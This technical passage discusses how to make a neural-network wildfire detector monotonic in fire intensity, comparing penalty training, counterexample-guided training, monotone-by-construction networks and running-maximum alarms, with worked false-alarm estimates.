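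Wang and colleagues write that the penalty "explicitly enforces" a non-increasing estimate, but they do not report how often the estimate rose. Their method averages 50 runs with randomly disabled neurons, so two estimates from the same window can differ. The estimate could therefore rise by chance even if the network had no violations in a single fixed run.

A network trained with a monotonicity penalty can still be proven monotonic if a verifier checks it. Liu and colleagues raise the penalty's weight until the network passes their slope test, which certifies that it is monotonic.

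### Training on counterexamples

A more targeted method trains on the violations that a solver finds. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) introduces such a method, COMET, for ReLU networks. The solver looks for two ordered inputs whose scores are in the wrong order, and training continues on these inputs with corrected target values. The wildfire project instead uses its counterexamples to choose new training data.

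Retraining can remove one violation and create another, so it guarantees nothing until a complete search finds no more. COMET therefore has a separate technique that enforces monotonicity at prediction time. A general way to do this is to replace the score with the highest score of any input that is no larger:

$$F(x) = \max_{x' \le x} f(x').$$

*Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) calls such a function the "smallest non-decreasing majorant", since it is the lowest monotone function that never lies below $f$. For the toy network's score as a function of intensity, $F$ stays at 1.2 from intensity 1.2 to 1.76, where the original score returns to 1.2. With $\tau = 1.1$, the system would detect every fire with intensity above 1.1. But for a network with many inputs, computing $F$ exactly means solving an optimisation problem for every prediction.

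In Runje and Shankaranarayana's comparison, COMET had a squared error of 8.81 on Auto MPG, close to the 8.37 of their own method. They object that COMET's solver is slow and that training may need many rounds.

### A detector that rises with every pixel

The wildfire detector could be made monotone by construction in all 625 pixels of the current frame. Each first-layer filter's nine weights for the current frame would have to be non-negative, but its nine weights for the earlier frame could have any sign. All weights in later layers would also have to be non-negative. The max-pooling layers could stay because a maximum never falls when its inputs rise. Using reflected ReLUs in some layers would avoid the convexity limit.

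This detector would be globally consistent for every background and every non-negative target pattern, so the 2,011 intensity queries would be unnecessary. The blur requirement would also be easier to verify if the manufacturer's patches contain no negative values. A brighter fire would then never score lower, so the verifier would only have to check the lowest intensity $I_0$, leaving three unknowns instead of four.

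However, this extreme requirement covers every brightening of the current frame, so a uniformly hot patch of ground can also trigger the alarm. The detector can still subtract warmth that appears in the earlier frame, but not warmth that arrives between the frames, for instance when sunlight breaks through a cloud.

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much this could increase false alarms. Suppose a fire raises the change between frames by 1 in pixel $p$ and by 0.5 in its neighbour $q$. Each pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and sunlight adds the same random change to both pixels, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

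| Score | Fire signal | Standard deviation without fire | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p - q$ | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.02% |
| $p$ | 1 | 0.51 | 2.5% |

The last column assumes that changes are normally distributed and that the threshold detects half of the fires. The score $p$ is the best weighted sum with non-negative weights, but it produces about 120 times as many false alarms as the contrast $p - q$.

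How much the constraint hurts performance depends on the scene. In this model, the best weighted sum gives $q$ a negative weight only if the shared changes are larger than the pixel noise. When there is little shared change, adding the neighbour's signal helps, so the constraint doesn't hurt performance.

A compromise is to require monotonicity only where the fire can appear. The simulator places blurred fires in the central 5 × 5 pixels, so the other 600 pixels of the current frame could have unrestricted weights. Global consistency would still hold for every non-negative pattern inside the central patch, and the detector could subtract warming that affects the whole crop. In the model, a pixel $r$ outside the patch receives the sunlight but no fire. The score $p - r$ has a signal of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.14, which gives it twice the signal-to-noise ratio of $p - q$.

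Ordinary convolutional layers use the same weights everywhere, so they cannot treat the centre differently. One of Runje and Shankaranarayana's designs avoids this problem by processing the unrestricted inputs in an arbitrary network and combining the result with the monotone inputs in later monotone layers. The guarantee would not cover fires outside the central patch, and a small warm rock inside the patch could still cause a false alarm.

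Elbit could measure how monotonicity affects false alarms by training an unrestricted detector and both monotone versions on the same data. It would then set each detector's threshold to give the same detection rate and count the alarms in recordings without fires.

### A running maximum over time

A simpler guard works outside the network. The system stores the highest score so far for each place on the ground,

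$$M_t = \max(M_{t-1},\, f(W_t)),$$

and compares $M_t$ with the threshold. This is equivalent to holding every alarm until an operator resets it, so false alarms persist too. Suppose the system scores one crop of a place per second, and each score has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being a false alarm. After an hour, the chance that a false alarm is standing there is about 30%, and after ten hours it is 97%. The maximum therefore needs a higher threshold than a single score, which makes faint fires harder to detect. A maximum over only the last few minutes would limit the accumulation, but real alarms would expire too.

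Wang and colleagues use the opposite kind of safeguard in their fault alarm, which triggers only after three consecutive readings above the threshold. This suppresses brief errors but delays real alarms. The same rule could also make a two-frame detector miss a steady fire if the preprocessing fails.

A running maximum does not make the network monotone in intensity. Suppose the preprocessing works perfectly and a fire grows from intensity 1.2 to 1.6. With $\tau = 1.1$, the toy network's first score of 1.2 raises the alarm, and the maximum keeps it on when the score falls to 1.04. If the aircraft's first observation of the same fire is at intensity 1.6, the system misses it because the score is 1.04 and there is no higher earlier score.
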